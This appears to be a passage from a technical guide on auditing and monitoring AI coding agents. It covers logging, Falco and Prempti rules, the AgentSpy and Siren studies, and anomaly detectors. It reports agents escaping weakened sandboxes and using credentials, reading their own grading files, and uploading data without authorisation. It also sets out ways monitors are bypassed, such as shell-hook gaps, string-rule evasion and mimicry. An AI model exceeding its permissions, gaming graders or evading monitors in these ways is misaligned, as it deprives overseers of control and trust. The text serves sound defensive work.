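Neither export detects misbehaviour by itself. Anthropic leaves baselines, anomaly detection and alerts to the customer's own monitoring system. In OpenAI's (2026) account of its internal process, security software on an employee's machine raises an alert about something Codex did, and an AI triage agent then reads the Codex logs to find the original request, the approvals, the tool results and any blocked connections. The triage agent passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether to escalate. The sample configuration in that account turns on prompt logging, without which the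 triage agent would have no request to read. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the triage is right.

### Checking the agent's account against independent records

The agent's own software writes all these records, but the model generates some of their contents. When the harness logs a tool call, it records what it executed, so the entry is reliable as long as nobody alters the harness or the file. The model's explanation of why it made the call is just more generated text, and may be wrong even if nobody has tampered with anything.

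*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes that agents write such explanations in a fixed format. At each step, the agent would record what it intends to do, what it concludes from the result and how that changes its plan. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a database failure first rules out a problem resolving the database's name to an address. It then finds that one server has stopped accepting connections and changes its plan to focus on that server. With thousands of records in this format, a company could check how often its agents change plan, or what usually comes before a wrong diagnosis.

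They acknowledge that an agent may invent a tidy reason after the fact or fill in the fields with plausible but empty text. They reply that doctors' case notes are self-reported too and still useful. They also propose checking the part of the account that concerns actions, by capturing those actions independently in three ways:

- A wrapper around each tool server (a separate program that offers tools to the agent) logs every request and response.
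- A hook in the Bash shell logs each command and its arguments before the command runs.
- A file watcher logs when files in the agent's working directories appear, change or disappear.

The logs go to a directory that the agent can read but not modify, and the operator also makes this directory available on the host. After the session, a script compares the logs with the agent's account, looking for actions the agent left out or made up and for differences in the tool or inputs. It then writes the resulting fidelity score, between 0 and 1, into the record. In the authors' deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn. Comparing inputs can catch this kind of error without anyone needing to know the model's reasoning.

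That example is the closest thing to a result in the paper. Vispute and Kadam report no fidelity scores and have only planned their evaluation. They estimate that their records would take 4 to 22 times less space than the saved states some agent frameworks keep, but they base this on one made-up ten-step investigation.

The capture also has gaps. A command can start a different shell, or start Bash with an empty environment, and the shell hook won't load, so the paper's claim that the agent can't disable the hook seems too strong. The file watcher doesn't log reads, so the independent logs, such as Docker's events, would miss a Python script that opened the credentials file. The Linux audit rules in the worked run would catch a refused attempt to open that file. Tools such as AgentSight try to link this kind of system activity to the prompt behind it.

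A high fidelity score means only that the agent's account is accurate. An agent that read a forbidden file and reported it truthfully would score well. The score is most useful for deciding how far to trust a record as evidence, and the auditor still has to compare the agent's actions with the rules.

### What a complete record must contain

An accurate record can still omit something the auditor needs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists what a full record should contain. The paper is about benchmark tests, but most of its list also applies to an agent in a container.

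| Part | What it includes | What an auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task, rules, available tools, stopping conditions, system prompt | Whether the agent broke a rule it had been given |
| Execution | Model output, reasoning where available, tool calls, results, errors | How the agent reached its result, for example by fixing a bug or copying the fix from the project's history |
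| Outputs | Final answer, and the grader's instructions and decision | Whether the agent failed or the grader made a mistake |

Outside a benchmark there is usually no grader, so the auditor has to check the actual outcome.

The paper's case study shows how much the inputs and grading can matter. Kirgis and colleagues examined 50 customer-service tasks from the τ-Bench Airline benchmark. They read the transcripts alongside the instructions and expected answers, and found faults in 25 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had been told to follow; the rest had ambiguous instructions or errors in the database or grading. Across 13 models, agents completed an average of 20.8% of tasks on all five attempts, and 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded. Some of this rise may come from how the researchers searched, since they began with tasks that almost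 every agent failed, and removing hard tasks raises any average. They did check each task by hand, however, and could not have found the faults from a list of passes and failures alone.

The main thing missing from OpenClaw's files is the exact prompt that it assembles for each model call. That prompt can include memory files that have since changed. The auditor can recover some earlier versions from the transcript, which records edits the agent made with its own tools but not changes the user made in a text editor. If an agent follows a bad instruction from a memory file and the user then corrects the file, the auditor may find the action but not the instruction that caused it.

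An incomplete record can still be useful, because a single tool call and its result can establish that an agent deleted a database. To rule out a deletion, the auditor needs a record of the whole run, including the sub-agents and scheduled jobs.

### What disappears with the container

In the worked run the harness is on the host, so deleting the container leaves the transcript untouched. Many operators put the whole agent inside the container instead. Stopping such a container keeps its files, but removing it deletes everything in its own file system, including OpenClaw's transcripts (even the renamed ones), index, scheduled job history and runtime log. Docker also deletes the output that `docker logs` shows. If a container was started with the `--rm` option, Docker removes it as soon as its main process ends, leaving no time to copy the files.

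The records kept elsewhere survive: saved Docker events, the host's audit log, the proxy's log and any telemetry the agent had already exported. These would still contain the agent's commands, but they would include the user's requests only if someone had switched on prompt logging.

The usual remedy is to store the agent's files in a directory that remains after the container is deleted. OpenAI's example container for Codex does this for command history and configuration. An operator who does the same for OpenClaw needs to include `/tmp/openclaw` as well as `.openclaw`, or the log will be deleted with the container and the check for missing tool calls will be impossible. An agent that can write to the shared directory can still alter or delete the files, so the operator also needs a copy on another machine.

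## Fixed rules over system calls and tool calls: Falco and Prempti

An agent's run can leave far more records than anyone will read, so operators usually have a program search them. The simplest kind of search uses fixed rules, written in advance to describe suspicious events, and raises an alert whenever an event matches one. Falco, an open-source security tool, applies such rules to the system calls of a Linux machine. In May 2026 its developers released Prempti, which applies the same kind of rule to an agent's tool calls. Unlike learned baselines, fixed rules need no history of normal behaviour, so they work from the first run, but they catch only what their authors thought of.

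### How Falco turns a system call into an alert

Falco runs on the host, outside the containers it monitors, and reports events without blocking them. It handles each event in four steps:

1. A recorder in the kernel, usually built on eBPF, passes Falco a system call with its arguments and result.
2. Falco adds context that the call lacks, such as the program's full command line, its parent process and the container it is running in.
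3. Falco tests the event against the condition of each rule, which is a logical expression that is either true or false.
4. If the condition is true, Falco fills in the rule's output, a template with slots for details such as the file name, and writes the result as an alert with a priority.

Because of the second step, the auditor doesn't have to match process numbers to containers, and a rule can cover containers only. For example, one rule in Falco's *Default Rules*, which the project's maintainers publish, has three main conditions: the event must be an outgoing connection, come from a container, and have 169.254.169.254 as its destination. Cloud providers use that address for a metadata service, which gives a virtual machine its settings and sometimes temporary passwords.

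Falco's maintainers also grade the rules by maturity, and by default Falco loads only those graded stable. The metadata rule has a lower grade, incubating, so a fresh installation would not raise an alert when an agent contacted that address. An administrator has to install the incubating rules separately.

### One rule, line by line

SSH is a common way to log in to other machines, and its users keep their private keys in a directory called `.ssh`. An incubating rule named "Read ssh information" covers that directory. Its main parts are:

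| Part | Text of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Condition, first line | `open_read or open_directory` | A program opened a file for reading, or opened a directory |
| Second line | `user_ssh_directory or fd.name startswith /root/.ssh` | The path is in the `.ssh` directory of a user or of root |
| Third line | `not user_known_read_ssh_information_activities` | The administrator has not listed this activity as an exception |
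| Fourth line | `not proc.name in (ssh_binaries)` | The program is not one of SSH's own |
| Output | `file=%fd.name`, followed by similar slots | The alert gives the file, user, program, parent and command line |
| Priority | `ERROR` | The alert ranks above a warning |
| Tag | `T1005` | The code for collecting local data in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques |

If an agent ran `cat ~/.ssh/id_rsa` to print a private key, all four lines would be true and Falco would raise an alert. An ordinary `git push` over SSH would raise none, because git starts SSH's own program to read the key. But if a user asked an agent to find out why a push was failing and the agent printed `~/.ssh/config`, Falco would raise the same alert with a different file name, even though that file normally contains settings and no secrets.

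The `open_read` in the first line is shorthand that Falco's rules define elsewhere, and it matches only successful attempts to open a file. The matching shorthand for writing, `open_write`, has the same limit because its definition includes the test `fd.num>=0`, as shown in OpenStack's documentation, which reproduces some of these definitions. The kernel gives each opened file a number, which is negative if the attempt failed. A rule built on `open_read` would therefore miss the refused read of `/srv/deploy/credentials` in the worked run, even if the administrator had added that path. Catching it takes a separate rule for failed opens.

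Rules that test a path can also miss a file that has a second name. Falco has a stable rule for one form of this problem, which raises an alert when a program creates a hard link (another name for the same file) to certain sensitive files. The output template for "Read ssh information" contains no container name, so the administrator should check that Falco's settings add one before relying on the alerts.

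### Patterns worth a rule

The table lists seven patterns that deserve a rule in a container that runs an agent. Each also has an innocent double.

| Pattern | Event that reveals it | Harmless act that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reading credentials | A program opens a private key, password file or cloud credentials file | A deployment script reads the password it needs |
| Touching the Docker socket | A process in the container connects to `/var/run/docker.sock` | A test suite starts a temporary database in another container |
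| Contacting a cloud metadata address | An outgoing connection to 169.254.169.254 | A cloud provider's software library looks for its settings |
| Running a newly written binary | A program launch from a file created after the container started | The agent compiles the user's program and tries it |
| Opening a shell | A launch of `sh` or `bash` | The harness runs any ordinary command |
| Scanning the network | A launch of a scanner such as `nmap`, or connections to many addresses or ports within seconds | A script checks which of several development servers is running |
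| Editing the agent's own configuration | A process opens a file in `~/.claude/` or `~/.codex/` for writing | The harness saves a setting that the user has changed |

The Docker socket is the file through which programs send requests to Docker's daemon. Access to it usually gives control of every container on the host. Few agents need that much control, so an alert is worth reading promptly. The operator can make the rule more useful by withholding the socket from containers that don't need it, so that any attempt to connect stands out.

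Shells are at the other extreme, because coding agents start them routinely. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recorded the system calls of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They work at Sysdig, which sells security products based on Falco. In one session they counted five rounds of the agent loop in ten seconds, each with a new shell that ran one command and exited. The user received a single response, while the kernel recorded 64 program launches. Alerting on every shell would produce too many alerts for an auditor to review, but a shell started by a web server is still suspicious, and Falco has a rule for that.

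Network scans are also difficult to detect, because Falco tests each event separately. A rule can match the launch of `nmap` but can't count how many addresses a Python script has tried. The operator has to count them in the monitoring system that receives the events. Even the simple rule for network tools needs adjusting, according to the Falco project, or it will produce many alerts about legitimate use.

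Detecting the configuration pattern requires knowing which processes belong to the agent. Hernández and Lo Prete wrote a rule that raises an alert when any process outside the agent's own family touches its configuration directory. This catches attempts by other processes to steal the agent's access tokens. The rule would presumably exempt a shell that the agent started, so an operator worried about agents loosening their own restrictions needs a second rule. Hernández and Lo Prete also recommend an alert whenever someone starts an agent with an option that turns off its safety controls. Falco can recognise that option from the command line before the agent does anything.

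Identifying the agent is harder on a developer's laptop than in a container. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex run as three different kinds of program, and Gemini CLI shares its interpreter with unrelated software. In a container dedicated to one agent, the container's name is usually enough to identify the agent.

Many of Falco's rules are written for servers that rarely change, but agents change their environment constantly. With the incubating rules loaded, the `pip install` in the worked run would probably raise an alert with priority `ERROR`, because one rule matches any package manager started in a container. Another rule matches `curl` when the environment variable `HTTP_PROXY` is set, since attackers can use that variable to redirect traffic. It would also raise an alert if the operator had set the variable as a safety measure, to send the agent's traffic through the approved proxy.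 The attempt to read the credentials would raise no alert, although it deserves more attention than either of these events.

### Weaknesses in the container's set-up

Some alerts concern how the operator started the container, so they are useful before the agent runs its first command. SandboxEscapeBench, the container-escape benchmark that Claude Mythos Preview saturates, is a useful guide to which of these to include. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built it with the University of Oxford. Its 18 scenarios cover the software that manages containers, the software that runs them and the kernel. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, models told to escape often did so in scenarios based on two common mistakes: exposed Docker sockets and privileged containers, which have nearly all the powers of the host's administrator. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* adds host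 directories that the container can write to.

Falco has rules for several of these mistakes. It can raise an alert when a container starts in privileged mode, with unusually strong powers, or with access to a sensitive host directory. The first two rules are incubating and have the low priority `INFO`, but Falco's guidance is to treat any other alert from a privileged container as more suspicious. For a container that runs an agent, it makes sense to raise the priority or, better, to refuse to start the container.

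AISI also lists unpatched container software among the weaknesses that models can exploit. System calls do not show whether software is out of date, so the operator needs an inventory of versions to check for this weakness.

### Prempti: rules on tool calls before they run

Prempti runs its checks in the agent's harness rather than in the kernel. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, describes Prempti as an experimental project that runs as an ordinary program beside the coding agent, without administrator rights or a kernel recorder. It supports Claude Code on Linux, macOS and Windows, and its developers plan to add Codex.

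When the model requests a tool call, a hook in the harness sends the request to Falco before anything runs. Falco checks the request against rules in its usual format, with new fields such as `tool.name`, `tool.input_command` and `tool.file_path`. Depending on the verdict, Prempti allows the call, denies it and gives the agent a reason, or asks the user. In monitor mode, Prempti only records the verdict. Its developers recommend using this mode for a few sessions and adjusting the rules before blocking anything.

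The default rules prompt the user about files outside the project directory and deny access to sensitive directories such as `~/.ssh/` and `~/.aws/`. Others cover attempts to turn off the agent's sandbox, destructive commands, requests to the cloud metadata address, and changes that would persist after the session, such as new git hooks (scripts that git runs automatically). These overlap with the patterns in the table above.

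The rules match text, which makes them easy to read but also easy to get wrong. CNCF's sample rule denies commands that feed a downloaded script straight into a shell, a common way to run an attacker's code. It searches for strings such as `| bash` and `| sh`. As written, it would also deny a search of the documentation for the phrase `| bash`, and `cat package.tar | sha256sum`, which calculates a checksum, because `| sha256sum` begins with `| sh`. Yet it would allow an agent to save the same script to a file and run it with the next command. A few sessions in monitor mode would soon reveal the checksum problem, but not the missed case, because it triggers no alert.

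An example from the Prempti project shows a deeper limit. An agent writes a harmful program in C, compiles it with `gcc main.c -o main` and runs it with `./main`. Prempti's rules can test those two commands, but neither contains anything suspicious. If `main` then opens a private key and connects to an unknown server, the model makes no further tool call, so Prempti has nothing to test. Falco's kernel recorder can still report the system calls that open the file and make the connection. The source code would normally have passed through an earlier tool call that wrote `main.c`, but searching for strings is a poor way to work out what a C program does.

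Prempti also runs on the agent's side of the boundary. Hernández and Lo Prete argue that a control can't protect against a threat that has the same privileges. They were writing about the agents' built-in sandboxes, but the argument also applies to a hook that runs under the developer's own account, where a command from the agent could presumably alter it. CNCF does not present Prempti as a sandbox and recommends using it alongside one. An operator who can run both Prempti and system-call rules would do best to use Prempti to stop obvious mistakes and the rules to record what programs actually did. After any denial, the next few tool calls are worth reading, because the agent may try another way to get the same result.

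### AgentSpy: testing system-call rules on agents

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, measured how well system-call rules work on agents. AgentSpy starts each run in a fresh virtual machine and places the recorders inside it, where they can receive the agent's system calls. For its security test it uses Falco, but replaces the default rules with its own in four classes:

- reading credentials and secrets
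- changing or deleting files outside the agent's working directory
- running programs from untrusted locations, or gaining privileges
- connecting to hosts that are not on the task's list of permitted ones

The test used five malicious skills from a benchmark called Skill-Inject, one each for stealing data, destroying data, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and people share skills through public marketplaces. In each case the instructions tell the agent to run a script, and only the script contains the harmful commands. The transcript would therefore show one successful tool call, much like the `./main` example. The agent was Codex with the model gpt-5.1-codex-max, which the researchers chose because earlier work had found it easy to fool.

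They ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs in total:

| Runs | Number | Runs with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction removed | 25 | 0 |
| Instruction present, agent did not carry out the attack | 7 | 0 |
| Instruction present, agent carried out the attack | 18 | 14 |

The rules caught 78% of the attacks that took place and raised no false alarms. All four missed attacks were backdoors. The script for that case added an attacker's address to the project's git settings. The change was inside the working directory and made no connection, so it broke none of the rules. The harm would have come later, if the agent pushed code to that address. The researchers point out that a custom rule could flag new addresses in git settings, but adding an address is a normal part of some tasks.

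The 78% depends heavily on the choice of cases. The rules caught every attack of four kinds but missed every backdoor, the fifth kind, so the figure would have been lower with more backdoors in the test and 100% with none. An auditor can rely more on the finding that rules of this type catch an attack when it crosses a boundary and miss preparations that stay inside it.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging but limited evidence. If the true false-alarm rate were 9% of runs, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 32 harmless runs, and these 32 runs came from only five tasks. AgentSpy also installs the software a task needs before it starts recording, so the recordings leave out much of the activity that would set off Falco's default rules in an ordinary development container.

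The researchers found no significant slowdown from recording, but they ran each task only ten times with it and ten times without, which was enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

### Unusual acts in successful runs

Bühler and colleagues also used AgentSpy to look for odd behaviour in runs without an attack. They gave Codex 77 tasks from another benchmark, SkillsBench, and ran each task three times with each of three recent models. For these runs, they used the Linux audit system and a network recorder instead of Falco. AgentSpy counted the commands the agent ran, the files it read or wrote, and the hosts it contacted in each run.

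To compare two runs, it converts the counts into shares. For each type of resource, it then adds up the smaller of the two shares for every item and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

similarity = Σ min(pₐ, p_b) / Σ max(pₐ, p_b)

Suppose one run makes all its connections to Crossref, a database of scholarly papers, and another makes three quarters of its connections there and a quarter to Bing. The smaller shares for each host add up to 0.75 and the larger ones to 1.25, and dividing the first sum by the second gives a similarity of 0.6. AgentSpy averages this similarity over commands, files and hosts. In 92.2% of comparisons, groups of runs from one task were more similar than groups that included runs from another task, so the measure can help an auditor find a run that differs from the rest, but it doesn't show whether that run did anything wrong.

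For that, two of the researchers read the summaries by hand, covering 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the benchmark's tests. In 16 of them (18%), the agent had done something unrelated to the task in at least one run. Eight involved network access that nobody had requested, and five involved exploring the working directory's surroundings. In six, all with the model deepseek-v4-flash, the agent had read the files used to grade it. The test results alone would not have shown this. When the agent's intent was unclear from the system records, the researchers checked the transcript.

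### Siren: reaching outside the sandbox

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, November 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic that bears on how often an access attempt means trouble, which is a separate question from whether a rule can catch it. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox that the researchers have deliberately weakened, and places something that would help with the task outside the sandbox.

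According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the test has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandboxes, which range from light isolation to full virtual machines. Each sandbox has a flaw that is easy to find, because the researchers wanted to measure the model's choices more than its skill. The task is ordinary system administration, and the model can't always finish it without leaving the sandbox. An important file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service is placed outside. The prompts may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but they never give permission to leave. A second sandbox surrounds the first, so a model that gets out can't do real damage.

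Siren has three measures. The broadest is whether the model looked at or tried to access anything outside. A narrower one is whether it used what it found. The narrowest is what Anthropic calls misaligned use, meaning use that no reasonable reading of the scenario would permit.

| Models | Reached outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 21% to 32% of scenarios | 0.6% to 1.6% |
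| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not reported in the coverage | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not reported in the coverage | 25.8% |

The figures for the two older models come from Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes the misaligned-use figures as how often models "went rogue". That description leaves out the many more runs in which a model reached outside but stopped short of misuse.

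Suppose a rule raised one alert for every scenario in which a model reached outside, and no other alerts. For the recent models, at most about one alert in 13 would involve misaligned use, since they reached outside in at least 21% of scenarios and misused what they found in at most 1.6%. For Mythos 5, at least a quarter of the alerts would involve misaligned use, however often it reached outside. An auditor should therefore record which model was running, because the same alert can deserve very different levels of concern depending on the model.

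These proportions are specific to Siren. Anthropic does not offer Siren's rates as estimates for ordinary use, because it designed the scenarios to tempt the model and ran them without the safeguards in its products. Clubic reports that the recent models raised the possibility of a test in their reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. O'Rahilly and Kaviani could not tell whether suspicion or training made the newer models more careful, so the low rate of misaligned use may not hold when a model has no reason to suspect a test.

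### From an alert to a judgement about intent

Even when agents in Siren acted in misaligned ways, they were not usually trying to cause harm. In the typical case that Clubic describes, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it, apparently treating the task as permission. Anthropic has also described Claude models that "helpfully" escaped a sandbox. Bühler and colleagues recount a case at OpenAI in which an agent already had the right data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website, without authorisation, to get a web address it could cite. A rule that flags connections to unknown hosts could have caught the upload, but the alert would have looked like one for stolen data.

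An access attempt is therefore a reason to investigate, but the auditor can't tell from the alert alone what the agent was trying to do. For the refused read in the worked run, the auditor first has to check that the model asked for the file, as with a denied connection, and then check what the user had requested. Looking for the deployment password makes obvious sense if the user told the agent to deploy the project, but not if they told it to fix a spelling mistake.

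How an auditor should interpret an attempt also depends on the agent's instructions. When Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six rules to Siren's system prompt, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often, according to Infobae. Under one of the rules, the model had to stop and report when it needed access it didn't have. If an agent with that instruction goes looking for a password, an auditor can show from the system prompt and the tool call that it broke an explicit rule, without guessing at its motives.

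The agent's actions after an alert are often the best evidence, as with the search for other tokens after a failed login. The auditor therefore needs to save the records from the minutes after an alert as well as those leading up to it.

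## Learned profiles of normal behaviour: from system-call sequences to agent traces

A learned baseline is an alternative to fixed rules. The operator records a program's normal behaviour, and a detector later raises an alert when the program does something not in the recording. This can reveal an attack that no rule describes. Researchers first tried this on system calls in the 1990s, and several groups have recently tried it on the steps of AI agents.

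### Short sequences of system calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled two Unix programs: sendmail, which delivers email, and lpr, which sends files to a printer. They slid a short window along each program's system calls and recorded which calls followed which, ignoring arguments such as file names. To profile sendmail, they sent it 112 varied test messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs. With windows of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail produced pairs missing from the profile in 0.3% to 4.2% of comparisons. The normal messages necessarily produced none, because the profile included every normal pair.

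Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, changed the method to store whole windows of consecutive calls. They used windows of ten, but windows of three are enough to show how it works. Suppose a program's normal trace is `open, read, write, close, open, read, close`. Sliding the window along one call at a time gives five windows, which make up the profile:

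- `open, read, write`
- `read, write, close`
- `write, close, open`
- `close, open, read`
- `open, read, close`

The program later produces the trace `open, read, connect, write, close`. None of its three windows is in the profile, and the new call to `connect` might mean that an attacker is sending data out. Neither of the two windows in the trace `open, read, read, close` is in the profile either, but here the program makes a second read only because the file is longer. A detector that flags every unseen window would raise a false alarm on this trace.

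Hofmeyr and colleagues reduced such alarms by measuring how far each new window is from the profile. They counted the positions in which it differs from each normal window and took the smallest count:

| Trace | New window | A closest normal window | Positions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With `connect` | `open, read, connect` | `open, read, write` | 1 |
| With `connect` | `read, connect, write` | `read, write, close` | 2 |
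| With `connect` | `connect, write, close` | `read, write, close` | 1 |
| Harmless | `open, read, read` | `open, read, write` | 1 |
| Harmless | `read, read, close` | `open, read, close` | 1 |

With the threshold raised to two, the detector still flags the trace with `connect` and no longer flags the harmless one. But it now misses `open, read, connect, close`, because each of that trace's windows differs from a normal one in only one position.

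To measure false alarms in ordinary use, the researchers recorded lpr for two weeks on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They built profiles from 700 print jobs and set the threshold to catch the one lpr attack they had. The detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, which amounted to about two a day. Doubling the number of jobs in the profile halved the rate. Some of these alarms were still useful. For example, one came from a print job so large that lpr ran out of disk space for its log.

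*Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2007) compared the pair and whole-window methods on 33 days of records from a name server, using 21 days for the profile and 12 for the test. With windows of ten calls, the whole-window method raised about 34 false alarms a day and the pair method about one. The pair method raises fewer because it accepts combinations of calls that never occurred together in the profile data. This also makes it more vulnerable to mimicry attacks, in which the attacker arranges system calls to resemble normal ones.

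### Why the method suited programs with fixed code

Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work because most programs have static code, with system calls at fixed places in it. A program takes different paths through its code for different inputs, but the short sequences of calls along those paths recur. The researchers chose to profile programs rather than users because, as Hofmeyr and colleagues explained, a program like lpr has a limited job that rarely changes, while users do many different things and change their habits.

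An agent is more like a user in this respect, because the model can generate a new script for each prompt, and the Python interpreter then makes whatever system calls the script requires. A profile of `python3` from last week's data analysis would be a poor guide to this week's web scraping. The method also ignores system-call arguments, so a program that printed a deployment password could produce the same sequence as one that printed a project's README file.

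Even fixed programs need local profiles. The lpr profiles from MIT and the University of New Mexico shared only 141 windows, 29% of the MIT profile and 40% of the other. An operator today could reasonably apply this method to the parts of an agent's environment that do have fixed code, such as a proxy or database. There is little public data for adapting it to agents. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) points out that the established collections of system-call traces contain no context from language-model agents.

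### TraceAegis: the order and meaning of tool calls

Tool calls are a more promising basis for a profile because they are fewer and have readable arguments. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) profiles an agent from the logs of a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway records the order of the calls, their inputs and the tools' responses. TraceAegis doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

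One of their test agents works for a clinic. It looks up a patient's symptoms, asks a tool which departments to recommend, and fetches a checklist from each department. TraceAegis learns the profile in two stages:

1. It arranges the tools in levels according to their order in normal runs. Tools on one level can appear in any order, so a patient with two complaints may get the orthopaedics checklist before or after the psychiatry one. TraceAegis then splits each run into short chains, one per department.
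2. A language model summarises the conditions under which each chain normally occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis first checks whether a new run's chains follow a known order. If they do, a language model checks whether the conditions fit. TraceAegis flags any run that fails either check, and it uses no numerical score or threshold. For example, an agent that fetched a checklist before looking up any symptoms would fail the order check, and one that sent a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist would fail the conditions check.

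Liu and colleagues tested the clinic agent and one that handles a company's purchase requests, generating 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Using DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent and 280 of the 300 for the purchase agent. Runs with a familiar sequence but the wrong content were sometimes much harder to catch than runs with an unfamiliar sequence. On the purchase agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with an unfamiliar sequence whichever of five models it used, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 with the wrong content, depending on the model.

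The paper doesn't report false positives directly, but its other figures imply that the test included 300 normal runs per agent. They also imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 of the clinic agent's normal runs with DeepSeek-V3 and about 108 with the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT. An operator who switched to the smaller model to save money could therefore raise the false-positive rate from 3% to 36%.

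In a separate trial at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 attacks that altered the sequence or content of an agent's steps. The company's agent searched for software vulnerabilities in five stages, and one attack made it write its report before it had finished checking the code. Liu and colleagues do not report how many false alarms TraceAegis raised in this trial.

All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, so they resemble lpr more than a general coding agent, which may reasonably run tests before an edit, after it, or both. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) adds that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so an operator would have to prepare new ones for every new kind of work.

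### An autoencoder for whole runs

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a neural network to judge whether an agent's sequence of steps makes sense for the user's task. The steps may be phrases such as "Check roaming charges" or structured tool calls. Another network first converts the task and each step into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

The detector is a recurrent autoencoder. "Recurrent" means that it reads the steps in order, and an autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal runs, it should reconstruct a normal sequence well and an unusual one badly. Advani also trained it to place each task close to its own steps and far from the steps of other tasks, so that it could recognise a sensible plan for the wrong task. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

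total error = mismatch between task and steps + 0.5 × reconstruction error

Advani trained the detector on 5,752 normal runs from two public collections, Galileo and AgentAlign. GPT-5 created abnormal runs for testing by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into normal ones, such as closing the music app while handling a request for music charts. Advani then chose the alert threshold that gave the highest F1 score on a separate set of normal and altered runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies that raise an alert). Although training used only normal runs, choosing the threshold required examples of the anomalies the detector was meant to find.

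F1 was 0.88 on the Galileo test runs and 0.94 on AgentAlign. The precision, recall and sample sizes imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 10% of normal Galileo runs and 4% of normal AgentAlign runs. These rates might be acceptable if an alert only triggers a quick automatic check, but not if a person has to read every flagged run.

Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections, where it caught 86% of 3,802 abnormal runs and 92% of 184 failed ones. Neither test included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The results suggest that the detector can recognise anomalies that GPT-5 didn't write, but the tests didn't measure its false-positive rate on outside data.

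The detector's main advantage is speed. It takes 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, while the fastest general language model that Advani accessed online took 557. But one of the slower models, Gemini Flash 1.5, scored slightly higher on the main test, with an F1 of 0.95 against the detector's 0.92. The detector also does worse on longer runs, because it compresses every run into 128 numbers, whatever its length. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, and a coding agent's run can contain hundreds.

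### Learning from successful runs

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes OAT, which scores each step of a run already known to have failed. Step scores help an auditor locate the failure within the run, which a single score for the whole run does not. OAT learns only from successful runs, which operators can collect without labelling errors.

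OAT's input is a model's hidden states, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. These are not part of ordinary container logs. An auditor with a transcript could obtain similar numbers by passing the text through an openly available model, and the researchers found that using a different model from the agent's own reduced accuracy only slightly. OAT learns how the hidden states normally develop over a successful run and reconstructs what they should be at each step. The anomaly score of step *t* is the squared distance between the actual state *h* and the reconstructed state *ĥ*:

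score(t) = ‖h(t) − ĥ(t)‖²

The researchers collected 103 successful runs on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and trained OAT on about 80% of them. They used the rest to set the threshold so that 80% of normal steps fell below it. OAT therefore flags about one normal step in five by design. Successful runs averaged about seven steps, so a typical one would contain one or two flagged steps. This rules out using OAT with that threshold as a live alarm on every run, a use it was not built for.

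On 88 failed runs whose errors the researchers had marked by hand, OAT had a precision of 44% and a recall of 48%. More than half of the steps it flagged were not marked errors, and it missed about half of the marked errors. GPT-5, asked to find the errors by reading each run, had a precision of 22% and a recall of 18%. OAT's F1 of 0.44 was only slightly better than the 0.41 reached by Isolation Forest, a simpler statistical method from 2008 that scored each step on its own.

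Yeh and colleagues also examined cases where OAT failed. In one, the agent had to find a crime record in a local file. It failed to identify the right tool at step 1, searched unproductively, and reported at step 11 that it could not access the file. OAT gave step 11 a high score and step 1 an unremarkable one. The researchers suggest that step 1 looked normal because agents in successful runs can also remark that no suitable tool is available before finding another way. An admission of failure at the end is presumably rarer in successful runs, which would explain step 11's high score.

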